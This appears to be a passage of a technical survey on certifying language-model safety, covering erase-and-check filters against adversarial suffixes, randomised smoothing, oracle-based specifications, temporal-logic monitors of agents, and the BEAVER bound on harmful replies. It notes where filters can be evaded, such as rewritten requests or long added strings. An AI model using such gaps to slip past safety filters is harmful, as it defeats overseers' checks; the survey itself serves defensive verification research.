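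More runs also mean more chances for a false alarm, since one mistaken label rejects a safe prompt. When checking for strings added at the end, erase-and-check still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When checking for inserted blocks, Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell so quickly that the researchers stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT stayed at 98%, probably because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts. The theorem does not limit false alarms. A filter that labels every prompt harmful would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the certified rate means little without the accuracy on safe prompts.

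The guarantee therefore covers only requests that the filter recognises without any added text. AdvBench requests are mostly blunt, such as a demand for instructions to build a bomb, and DistilBERT was trained on other requests from the same collection, so its perfect score may not carry over to subtler ones. Even for similar requests, 120 successes out of 120 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 97.5%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the request, because the perturbation set includes only additions to it.

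The proof does not cover versions of the method that use less computation. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, taking 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another version, which repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, caught over 94% after nine rounds. Both results apply only to the attack that Kumar and colleagues tried, and a different attack could evade detection more often.

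### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also treats the model as a black box, but it replaces the model's single answer with a vote. The smoothed classifier runs the model on many randomly changed copies of the input and returns the most common label. In the standard version, the random change is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every number in the input. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed label stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

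R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where R is the certified radius, measured in straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With only two labels this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof works because a small shift in the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, whatever the model does with them. Applied to embeddings, however, the formula certifies a ball, with all the drawbacks that balls have for text. A version better suited to text hides words at random. Suppose each copy shows the model only k of the n words, and an attacker replaces r words with anything at all. If none of the replaced words is visible, the copy is the same as before the attack. This happens with probability C(n − r, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The attack can therefore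 lower p_A by at most

Δ(r) = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k),

and the label is safe as long as p_A − Δ(r) is greater than ½. The certified radius is now a number of words, the largest r that meets this condition.

In a 20-word sentence where each copy shows two words and p_A is 0.8, replacing three words lowers p_A by at most 0.28, which leaves it above ½, but replacing four could lower it by 0.37. The radius is therefore three words, and it covers every possible replacement, including antonyms and nonsense. However, the model has to classify the sentence from only two words. If each copy shows ten words, changing one word affects half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify a one-word change.

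Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large model, so the certifier estimates it from samples and uses a lower bound that holds with a stated confidence. The resulting statistical certificate has a chance of error, which was between 0.1% and 5% in the systems that Casadio and colleagues survey. Those systems used between 5,000 and about 30,000 samples. The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of samples. If all 5,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least 0.9991 with 99% confidence, which limits the Gaussian radius to about 3.1σ.

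In return, smoothing works on much larger models. Most of the transformers in the survey's list of smoothing methods have around 100 million parameters, and the largest has around a billion. The transformers with deterministic certificates have about a million. But the certificate from smoothing applies to the vote, not to a single ordinary run of the model, so a service would need many runs for every query to offer the guarantee.

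Kumar and colleagues report that erase-and-check gives significantly better guarantees than smoothing for harmful prompts. The main reason is that a safety filter only needs to resist attempts to make a harmful request look harmless, since few people try to do the reverse. Erase-and-check can therefore reject a prompt if any one version of it looks harmful. Smoothing takes a majority vote across versions, which an attacker can sway more easily as the added string grows longer than the request. Both methods also depend on a short list of labels, so a vote on a chatbot's replies would first need an oracle to decide which replies count as the same.

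## Stating what a generated text must satisfy

The required output of a classifier is easy to write down. With ten classes, the correct class must score higher than each of the other nine, which gives nine inequalities. The same format works for one step of a language model. GPT-2's most probable next token stays the same as long as 50,256 inequalities hold, one for each other token in its vocabulary.

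Neither specification covers a whole answer, which takes many runs of the network and usually involves random sampling. Even without sampling, requiring every token of a 20-token reply to stay the same would take about a million inequalities over 20 copies of the network. This requirement would rule out harmless rewording, such as "Certainly" for "Sure", and a harmful reply would satisfy it as long as the reply never changed.

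A useful specification separates acceptable texts from unacceptable ones. Nobody can list all the possible texts, so researchers supply an oracle that checks one text at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines this oracle as a deterministic function Φ that returns true if a complete reply satisfies the property and false otherwise.

### Word lists, patterns and classifiers

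The simplest property forbids certain tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) give the example of a blacklist, where a reply is a violation if it contains any token on the list. Each reply can be checked with a lookup, but whoever wrote the list decides what counts as a violation. A model can produce a forbidden word as several tokens, so matching whole strings is often safer. To test for privacy leaks, Wadhwa and colleagues count a reply as a violation if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, though this would miss an address written with "at" instead of "@".

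Other properties require the text to match a pattern or a grammar. A date field, for instance, might have to contain four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. A pattern matcher can check this format, but it would accept an impossible date such as 2026-99-99. A grammar can also describe nested structures, such as the brackets in a program, which a parser can check. Patterns can also describe text that the model must not produce. For C and C++ code, Wadhwa and colleagues use the detection rules of CyberSecEval, a security benchmark. A completion violates the property if it matches one of these rules when read together with the code before it. No program can decide in general whether code is secure, so the rules are a substitute for the property developers care about.

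No list or grammar adequately defines toxic language, so a trained classifier serves as the oracle. *BEAVER* uses Detoxify, which gives a text a toxicity score, and counts a score of 0.5 or more as a violation. A language model can also serve as the judge if it runs deterministically. Nazeri and colleagues allow human moderators as well, although a person may judge the same text differently at different times and could hardly answer the thousands of queries an automated search makes.

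### Violations that later text cannot undo

In some specifications, no continuation can make an unacceptable text acceptable. Let Λ be the set of unacceptable texts up to some maximum length. Λ is closed under continuation if, for every text y in Λ, every text within that length that begins with y is also in Λ. Nazeri and colleagues require this of their specifications and compare a violation to a robot hitting an obstacle, which no later movement can undo. Researchers in formal methods call such requirements safety properties.

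A reply that breaks a ban on email addresses still breaks it after more tokens are generated, because the forbidden address is still there. More tokens can fix violations of some other rules. For example, "f(x" breaks a rule that brackets must balance, but adding ")" repairs it. Similarly, a medical answer that lacks a required warning can still end with one.

Because of closure, a verifier that finds a violation in the first two tokens of a 16-token GPT-2 reply can reject all of the roughly 10⁶⁶ continuations without generating them. Methods for bounding the probability of bad outputs rely on this.

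Classifier verdicts are not naturally closed, because a flagged text can become acceptable as it continues. "I could kill" may get a high toxicity score and "I could kill for a coffee" a low one. Wadhwa and colleagues make the property closed by counting a reply as toxic if Detoxify flags the reply or any beginning of it. This also makes the property stricter, since a harmless sentence with an alarming first half can now be a violation. For the code rules, they assume that violations persist, and Nazeri and colleagues assume the same about their oracle. If this assumption is wrong, a method that stops at the first flagged beginning can count texts as violations that would have turned out to be harmless.

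### Requirements about order

Many rules for automated agents concern the order of events. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas combine yes-or-no statements about each step, which can be a sentence or an action, with operators such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". For example, □(invoice → ◇paid) requires a payment to follow eventually whenever a valid invoice arrives. A labelling function, which may be a language model, decides which statements are true at each step, and the logic then determines the verdict.

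Their monitor rewrites the formula after every step to show what the record must still satisfy. If an invoice arrives without a payment, the remainder is ◇paid together with the original formula. A payment removes ◇paid. While the record is unfinished, the verdict can be "satisfied", "violated" or "neither yet". The invoice rule always stays at "neither yet", because a payment or another invoice can still come. Rules about finite texts therefore need a version of the logic in which every rule is either satisfied or violated when the text ends. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) uses this version for finite plans and describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models.

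Alamdari and colleagues proved that a "violated" or "satisfied" verdict holds for every possible continuation, provided the labelling function never makes a mistake. They then tested imperfect labellers on records of agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated environments. Small language models that only labelled the steps, while the logic determined the verdict, found violations at least as well as frontier models that judged the whole record. In controlled tests, language models became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. The correct answers in the main comparison came from the same logic with perfect labels, so the test measures how faithfully each method applied the formula, not whether the formula matched what its writer meant. A monitor also checks only the texts it is given, so it proves nothing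 about other replies that a model might have produced.

### Checking a tree of possible replies

A specification that covers many possible replies has to include probabilities, which probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express. P(F φ) is the probability that φ becomes true at some point, and P(G φ) is the probability that it stays true throughout. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied PCTL to six models with a tool called LLMChecker.

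The tool treats every partial text as a state and every possible next token as a transition with the probability that the model gives it. The oracle is a measure, chosen by the user, that assigns each text a whole number, for example positive if the text leans towards male terms and negative if it leans towards female terms. Including every token would make the tree far too large, so at each state the tool follows the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has taken k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead end. On 153 prompts, the three most probable tokens together had an average probability of over 90% in the Gemma models. An existing model checker then computes the exact answer for the reduced tree.

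| Start of the text | Property | Tokens | α and k | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Leans male at some point | 5 | 0.8, 15 | Mistral-7B 3.65%, Genstruct-7B 2.24%, Gemma-2B 0.20%, Llama 2-7B 0.03% |
| "The player won because" | Leans female at some point | 5 | 0.8, 15 | Mistral-7B 0.30%, Genstruct-7B 0.11%, Gemma-2B 0.01%, Llama 2-7B 0.00% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Closely matches the protected text at the end | 5 | 0.9, 5 | Gemma-7B 33%, Gemma-2B 6% |
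| "The exam was" | Clearly positive at some point | 4 | 0.9, 5 | Gemma-7B 10%, Llama 2-7B 1% |
| "Our story" | Readability stays above a threshold | 10 | 0.6, 3 | Gemma-2B 1.58%, Llama 2-7B 0.00% |

BERT and Gemma-7B produced nothing useful for the first prompt. The largest tree, for Mistral-7B, had about 260,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check, even though the continuation was only five tokens long.

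Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb conclude that four of the models are biased towards men on this prompt. The numbers are exact for the reduced tree but weak evidence about the full model. If each of five steps keeps 80% of the probability, the tree retains 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the rest goes to dead ends that the tool does not count. Mistral-7B's true probability of leaning male could then be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%. The readability result is even harder to interpret. If each of ten steps keeps 60%, the tree retains only 0.6% of the probability, so a low result may mainly mean that the tool explored little. In a smaller test on two-token continuations, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the result for Gemma-2B from 0.4% to 0.5% and the number of states from 499 to 9,637.

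### Replacing the model with an automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, published in October 2026, proposes replacing the model with a weighted automaton, which existing tools can analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states, and each token moves it between states along weighted transitions. To score a text, it multiplies the weights along each possible path through the states and adds up the products. Algorithms for comparing automata, or combining one with a pattern, are decades old and cover texts of any length.

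The translation first turns a one-layer transformer into a recurrent network, as ARC-Tran does. It then builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output on the row's beginning followed by the column's ending. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, is the number of states an exact automaton needs. Keeping only the r strongest components of the table gives an automaton with r states. Its error on any covered text is at most Cη, where η measures the discarded part and C grows polynomially with the text length, the vocabulary size and r.

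The obstacle is the size of the table, which would have about 2.5 billion rows and 6 × 10¹⁸ entries with GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens. The paper reports no experiment on a real transformer, and its theory covers one attention layer. The recurrent network also has to start with the last token's query before it has read that token, so the construction does not directly give one network for all texts.

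A second algorithm in the paper skips the translation and draws samples from a language model to test whether its output distribution is close to that of a given automaton. The specification is then ‖P − Q‖₁ < ε, where P is the model's distribution and Q the automaton's. The theorem states that, with high probability, the test accepts every model closer than ε and rejects every model further away. No finite sample can guarantee this for distances just above and just below ε, so the theorem needs a gap between the distances to accept and those to reject. Even with a gap, the required number of samples grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts, which makes the test impractical for a full vocabulary.

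### Agreement between answers

A specification can also compare a model's answers to related prompts without defining the right answer. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb replaced "player" in their first prompt with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock", and the probability of a male-leaning continuation changed considerably. A developer could require |P(x) − P(x′)| ≤ 0.05 for every pair of prompts x and x′ on a list, where P is the probability that the measure labels a reply male-leaning. A model that is equally biased on every prompt would still meet this requirement.

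Hyperproperties are requirements that compare several runs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give the classic example of global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs to get similar outputs. A variant allows the label to change near the boundary between two classes, where the network's confidence is low.

### What VNN-LIB can express

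VNN-LIB 1.0, the first version of the format in which the field's tools exchange specifications, could not express such comparisons. It described one network with one input and one output, and had no way to refer to a second network, a second run of the same network or a value inside the network. Users worked around this by merging several networks into one file, which kept verifiers from sharing bounds between identical copies. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that a one-line mathematical robustness property took a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The format had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning, so different tools accepted slightly different files.

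*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the foundations of a new version that removes most of these limits. A file can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and state that two are the same network or share a structure but have different weights. It can also name values in hidden layers. Every number has a declared type, and choosing "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding errors. The team also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and the tools could handle most of them.

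The format can now express some claims about language models. For example, a user can declare an attention head's weights as hidden values and require one of them to stay the largest. But every requirement is still a combination of "and", "or" and comparisons between arithmetic expressions, such as Y[0,1] ≤ 0.5. The format has no type for text, no operator for "eventually" and no way to describe a random draw. A user could in principle put a fixed number of generation steps into the network file, choose the most likely token at each step and forbid certain token IDs in the output. Stating the probability that a sampled reply is acceptable would require a sum over every possible reply.

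A richer format would solve only part of the problem. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about a program that contains a network into three steps. The first shows that the network has some numerical property. The second shows that this property still means something useful once other code converts real objects into the network's input numbers and its output numbers back into objects. The third derives the required behaviour of the whole program. VNN-LIB covers the first step. Vehicle, a specification language that some of the same researchers developed, also lets users describe the conversions and translates the result into queries for a verifier. For an aircraft controller, the conversion turns a number into an angle or a speed. For a chatbot, the second step would need a mathematical account of which output numbers lead to harmless text, and no such account exists.

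### When the oracle is wrong

A proof that relies on an oracle may therefore seem to prove little about harm. Let o be the probability that the oracle flags a reply, m the probability that a reply is harmful but the oracle passes it, and f the probability that a reply is harmless but the oracle flags it. The probability of harm is then

h = o + m − f.

A verifier can bound o with certainty, but its proof gives no information about m or f. If it proves that o is at most 1%, and 3% of all replies are harmful ones that the oracle misses, then up to 4% of the model's replies may be harmful.

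The standard reply is that this separates two errors. o describes the model, while m and f describe the oracle, and different people can work on each. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the oracle. They add that benchmarks and attack tests use the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would undermine those results as well. This is correct as a comparison with testing, since an evaluation that runs Detoxify on sampled replies has the same m and f and also has sampling error.

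It is less convincing as a defence of safety certificates, because people still have to estimate m by reading replies that the oracle passed. If they instead read 1,000 random replies to a prompt and find none harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence that h is at most 0.3%, without a verifier. The proof adds to this only if an estimate of m from one set of prompts also holds for others. That is doubtful when a developer has trained the model to satisfy the same oracle, since training may favour the harmful replies that the oracle misses.

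The problem is more serious for some properties than for others. A string match makes no mistakes about whether a reply contains a listed address, so it can fail only if the list omits private information that matters. Toxicity classifiers do make mistakes. An oracle that checks only the reply cannot detect some harms. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. An oracle without access to the airline's rules cannot distinguish a polite false statement about them from a true one.

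The objection is much weaker against proofs that a model is unsafe. A verifier that reports a high probability of violations can list the offending replies, including rare ones that random sampling would probably miss. People can then read the replies and discard the false alarms. They have no such list of the harmful replies that an oracle wrongly passed.

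## Bounding the probability of bad outputs for one prompt

Verifiers that bound a network layer by layer can cover many inputs at once but struggle with large models. BEAVER, by Wadhwa and colleagues, and a method by Nazeri and colleagues can handle larger models but cover only one prompt at a time. They bound the probability that the model's reply to that prompt violates a specification. Both take the model's next-token probabilities as given and prove the bound over the tree of possible replies, so they don't have to bound any layer.

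### The generation tree

The root of the tree is the empty reply, and each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. If a reply starts with "Sure" with probability 0.5, and a comma follows "Sure" with probability 0.4, then the reply starts with "Sure," with probability 0.2. The probabilities of an unfinished node's children add up to the probability of the node itself. A verifier can therefore account for all the probability without visiting every reply.

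Suppose a verifier has explored part of a tree. The finished replies that satisfy the specification have a total probability of 0.90, those that violate it have 0.02, and the unexplored branches have the remaining 0.08. The violation probability is therefore between 0.02, if all the unexplored replies satisfy the specification, and 0.10, if they all violate it.

Now suppose one unexplored node has a probability of 0.05. The verifier runs the model there and finds that the reply ends acceptably with probability 0.6, continues with a forbidden word with probability 0.2, and continues with some other token with probability 0.2. This adds 0.03 to the acceptable total and 0.01 to the violating total, and leaves 0.01 of the node's probability unexplored. The acceptable, violating and unexplored totals are now 0.93, 0.03 and 0.04, so the violation probability lies between 0.03 and 0.07. If the node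 had led only to harmless but unfinished replies, neither bound would have moved.

LLMChecker, by Gross and colleagues, builds the same kind of tree but leaves the discarded branches out of its result. BEAVER counts them as unresolved, which gives an interval that must contain the true probability.

### How BEAVER searches the tree

BEAVER is a form of branch and bound. It stores the explored replies in a trie, a tree in which replies with the same beginning share the nodes for that beginning. The unresolved leaves form what the paper calls the frontier. The algorithm works as follows:

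1. Select the most probable unresolved leaf.
2. If the reply is unfinished, run the model once and add a child for each possible next token.
3. If the reply is finished, apply the oracle and add the reply's probability to the acceptable total A or the violating total B.
4. Stop when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a tolerance ε, or when the budget of model runs is used up.

At every step, the probability of a violation lies between B and 1 − A, so a user can stop the search at any time and still have valid bounds. If later text cannot undo a violation, BEAVER can also apply the oracle to unfinished replies and drop a branch at its first violation.

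Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. The specification forbids some commands, including "rm", which deletes files, and "chmod", which changes permissions. The model's first word is "ls" with probability 0.60, "echo" with 0.15, "rm" with 0.12 and "chmod" with 0.05. With ε = 0.08 and an oracle that checks only finished replies, BEAVER runs the model eight times and bounds the probability of a violation between 0.09 and 0.42. If the oracle also checks unfinished replies, it rejects "rm" and "chmod" immediately, so BEAVER needs only five runs and the lower bound rises to 0.17.

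Selecting the most probable leaf is the fastest way to reach a given tolerance. A node is never more probable than its parent, so any search that expands one node at a time has to expand every unfinished reply with probability above ε. BEAVER expands only those. The probabilities of partial replies of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. For replies of up to 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, BEAVER needs at most 32,000 runs.

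However, the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved leaf, not their total. Thousands of leaves below ε can together hold much of the probability, so reaching the tolerance does not guarantee a narrow interval. In the toy example, the remaining gap is 0.33, although no single leaf exceeds 0.08.

A real vocabulary would add tens of thousands of children or more at each step. BEAVER keeps only the most probable tokens, at most 500 per node, and at most 10,000 unresolved leaves. It counts the probability of everything it discards as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound.

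### Results on models with up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models, the largest with more than 500 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2. The specifications forbade leaking email addresses from the Enron corpus, writing insecure C or C++ code, and writing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which included instructions designed to provoke violations, so the results do not describe ordinary use. Replies could have up to 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the other two.

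The table shows how many prompts BEAVER classified as risky, safe and open, in that order. A prompt is risky if the bounds prove that its violation probability is above 10%, safe if they prove that it is at most 10%, and open otherwise.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
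| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The email task was the easiest because the replies are short and the models put most of their probability on a few addresses. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 model runs per prompt, or about 3.5 seconds, compared with about two minutes per prompt in the other tasks. In the code task, BEAVER left 40 to 54% of the prompts undecided, depending on the model. Model size was not an obstacle, since a larger model only increases the compute needed for each run.

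The paper compares BEAVER with a sampling method that draws complete replies at random and adds the exact probability of each new reply to the bounds. With the same limit on model runs, sampling proved 52 of Gemma's toxicity prompts risky and BEAVER proved 281. The difference was smaller on insecure code, where sampling proved 485 prompts risky across the five models and BEAVER proved 592. Sampling wastes runs because it keeps drawing replies it has seen before and finishes replies that have already broken the rule.

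This baseline is weaker than ordinary sampling, though, because it ignores how often violations occur. If five of ten random replies are toxic, a developer can be more than 99% confident that the violation probability is above 10%. Ten replies take at most 320 model runs, while BEAVER averaged 595 on Gemma's toxicity prompts. Gemma's average violation probability on these prompts was between 68% and 97%, so ten replies would often be enough. At a threshold of 10%, BEAVER's main advantage over sampling is therefore that its results are certain, not that it is faster.

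BEAVER can also check reasoning models, which write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers sampled a chain, treated it as part of the prompt, and bounded only the answer that follows. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the code drafted in the chain passed the security rules in 164 cases, but BEAVER proved the answer risky in 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, so the answer was consistent with the draft, but reading the chain would not have revealed the risk.

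### A search guided by internal features

BEAVER explores the most probable replies first, so it may never reach a rare violation. Nazeri and colleagues search for violations directly, using the model's internal numbers as a guide. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted language model. They run the target model on both groups, average its internal numbers for each, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction v that should point towards harmful text. Each partial reply y then gets the score

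f(y) = (b/n + Σ cos(v, r(y))) · P(y),

where n is the number of tokens in y and P(y) is its probability. The sum runs over the model's layers, and r(y) stands for the internal numbers at each layer. The cosine is 1 if these numbers point in the same direction as v and −1 if they point the opposite way. The constant b gives short replies a bonus, so that the search does not abandon them too early.

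The search repeatedly expands the leaf with the highest score. It adds the K most probable next tokens, where K is 10 or 20 in the experiments, and applies the oracle to each new reply. If a reply is a violation, the search adds its probability to the lower bound and stops expanding that branch. Half of the computing budget goes to this search. The other half goes to extending the most promising leaves with the most probable token at each step, until they become violations or reach the maximum length.

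The lower bound is sound even if v has nothing to do with harm, because v affects only which branches the search explores. The oracle determines whether a reply counts as a violation, and the model provides the reply's exact probability. The search leaves a branch at the first violation, so it never counts the same probability twice. The sum therefore cannot exceed the true violation probability. If v is useless, the search might find no violations, and the lower bound of 0 would still be correct.

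Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on Phi-4 and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each experiment used one request for dangerous or illegal information, replies of up to 128 tokens, and a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. In most experiments, the oracle was a list of forbidden terms. When the search found a violation, the lower bounds on the probability of a violation ranged from 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. In five experiments, ordinary sampling with the same budget found no violations, so its lower bound was 0.

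A lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ proves that a violation is possible but gives almost no information about how often it happens. In the other two experiments, sampling at the highest randomness setting found violations in 2.5 to 10% of replies, which gave lower bounds of 0.06 to 2.7% with 95% confidence. The guided search proved lower bounds of less than 0.000001%, so it missed nearly all of the probability of a violation.

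The violating replies may be more useful than the bound. One experiment found a low-probability token that consistently ranked among the model's ten most likely choices and led to harmful replies when chosen. Developers can use such examples in further training.

Wadhwa and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of the guided search and compared it with BEAVER on 200 model-prompt pairs. BEAVER proved 92 of the pairs risky, while the guided search proved 51 risky despite using somewhat more model runs. But the test favors methods that find common violations, and the guided search was built to find rare ones.

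### Why upper bounds are harder

To raise the lower bound, a verifier only has to find some violating replies. To prove that violations have a probability of at most 1%, it has to classify replies with a total probability of at least 99% as acceptable. It also has to check each of these replies to the end, because a reply that begins acceptably can still become a violation.

There also tend to be many acceptable replies, each of them improbable. If a model had two equally likely tokens at each of 32 steps, it would have 4.3 billion possible replies, and classifying a million of them would cover only 0.02% of the probability. BEAVER had this problem with refusals. In 301 toxicity cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided in its reasoning to refuse. BEAVER proved that the answer that followed was risky in only nine of those cases, but it could prove that the answer was safe in only one, because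 a refusal can continue in many ways.

Nazeri and colleagues compute upper bounds using Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard statistical method based on random samples, rather than from the tree. With their small budget, these upper bounds were 4 to 28%.

A lower bound alone can be informative when a few replies account for most of the relevant probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a model reproduces a passage from its training data with at most a few changed tokens. The method keeps about 20 of the most probable partial replies at each step and adds up the probabilities of the final replies that match the passage. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, the lower bound was about 1%, which was 89% of the estimate from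 10,000 random samples. The search took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The method works because a memorised passage is much more probable than other text of the same length.

Estimating the probability of a rare bad output takes less computation than proving a bound on it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweights the replies to match the original model's probabilities. With 500 samples, the method can estimate violation probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, but the true probability can be higher or lower than the estimate.

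### Length, access and decoding settings

The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁷⁵ sequences of 16 tokens and 10¹⁵⁰ of 32. Dropping improbable tokens does not solve this problem. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) that the losses compound, so a tree that keeps 90% of the probability at each step may keep only 3.4% over 32 tokens.

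BEAVER's bounds narrow slowly as computation increases. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the average number of model runs from 219 to 6,126, but the average gap between the bounds fell only from 0.39 to 0.15, and 99 of the 300 prompts were still unresolved.

Limiting the length of replies makes the problem manageable but weakens the upper bound. BEAVER counts a reply that reaches 32 tokens as finished, so a "safe" verdict does not cover a violation at token 33. A lower bound still holds for longer replies if later text cannot undo a violation.

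Both methods need the model's token probabilities, and the guided search also needs the model's internal values. Developers can therefore use them on their own models, and outsiders can use them on models with public weights, but not on models they can access only through a text-only service. Each bound also applies to only one exact prompt. Changing a single word produces a new tree, which the old proof does not cover.

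The bounds also depend on how the software draws tokens. It usually divides the model's scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a lower temperature favours probable tokens more strongly. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 1. When they repeated the code task on Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the most probable tokens, the number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9 and the number of safe ones rose from 53 to 189. Always choosing the most probable token left no prompts open. Developers should therefore verify the settings they will use, which may also be easier to verify.

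Two runs of BEAVER with identical settings classified 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts differently, because the software that ran the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. The proof therefore applies only to the probabilities recorded during verification, and those in later use can differ slightly.

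## Statistical certificates over distributions of prompts

A bound for one prompt is little evidence of how a service will handle millions of different prompts, and BEAVER's tree search would have to start again for each one. A statistical certificate covers a distribution of prompts, which assigns a probability to every possible prompt. The tester draws prompts at random from this distribution, counts how often the model fails, and calculates a limit on the failure rate over the whole distribution, including prompts that were not drawn.

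### From samples to a bound

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a program that produces random prompts. This program defines the distribution D.
2. Draw n prompts independently and run the model once on each.
3. Let a judge, which is an oracle in the sense used earlier, mark each reply as a pass or a failure, and count the failures k.
4. Compute a confidence interval for p, the probability that the model fails on a random prompt from D.

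None of these steps uses the model's weights or token probabilities, so the method works on models that a company offers only as a service. A larger model makes each reply slower but does not loosen the bound.

If the draws are independent, k follows a binomial distribution, whatever the model and the prompts look like. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, needs nothing else. For a confidence level of 1 − α, its lower limit p_L and upper limit p_U solve

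Σ C(n, i) p_Lⁱ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summed over i from k to n,

Σ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. If k is 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k is n, the upper limit is 1. The second sum is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the failure rate were p_U. Any higher rate would make so few failures even less likely, so the method rules it out. With α = 0.05, the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole procedure.

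A safety claim needs only the upper limit, so the tester can put all of α into the second equation, which becomes (1 − p_U)ⁿ = α when there are no failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% then requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 samples. A single failure raises the number to 473. The two-sided version, which Nazeri and colleagues use, needs 368 samples even without failures because it allows only α/2 for each limit.

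For small failure rates, certifying a bound of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p samples with no failures. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 samples, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million, which would occupy one copy of a model for 35 days at one second per reply. Raising the confidence adds far fewer samples than tightening the bound does. For a 1% bound, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of samples from 299 to 459.

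The tester must also choose n and D before seeing any results. Nazeri and colleagues found that the interval's limits jump whenever the model gives a harmful reply, so a tester who stopped when the limits looked good could report an interval that is too favorable to the model.

### A distribution of medical questions

Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois, which also developed BEAVER, has built a series of such certifiers. LLMCert-C, first called QuaCer-C, measures how well a model answers questions about a text in its prompt. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) generate the questions from two knowledge graphs, databases of entities and the relations between them. PrimeKG is a medical graph, while Wikidata5m covers general knowledge and links each entity to the opening of its Wikipedia article.

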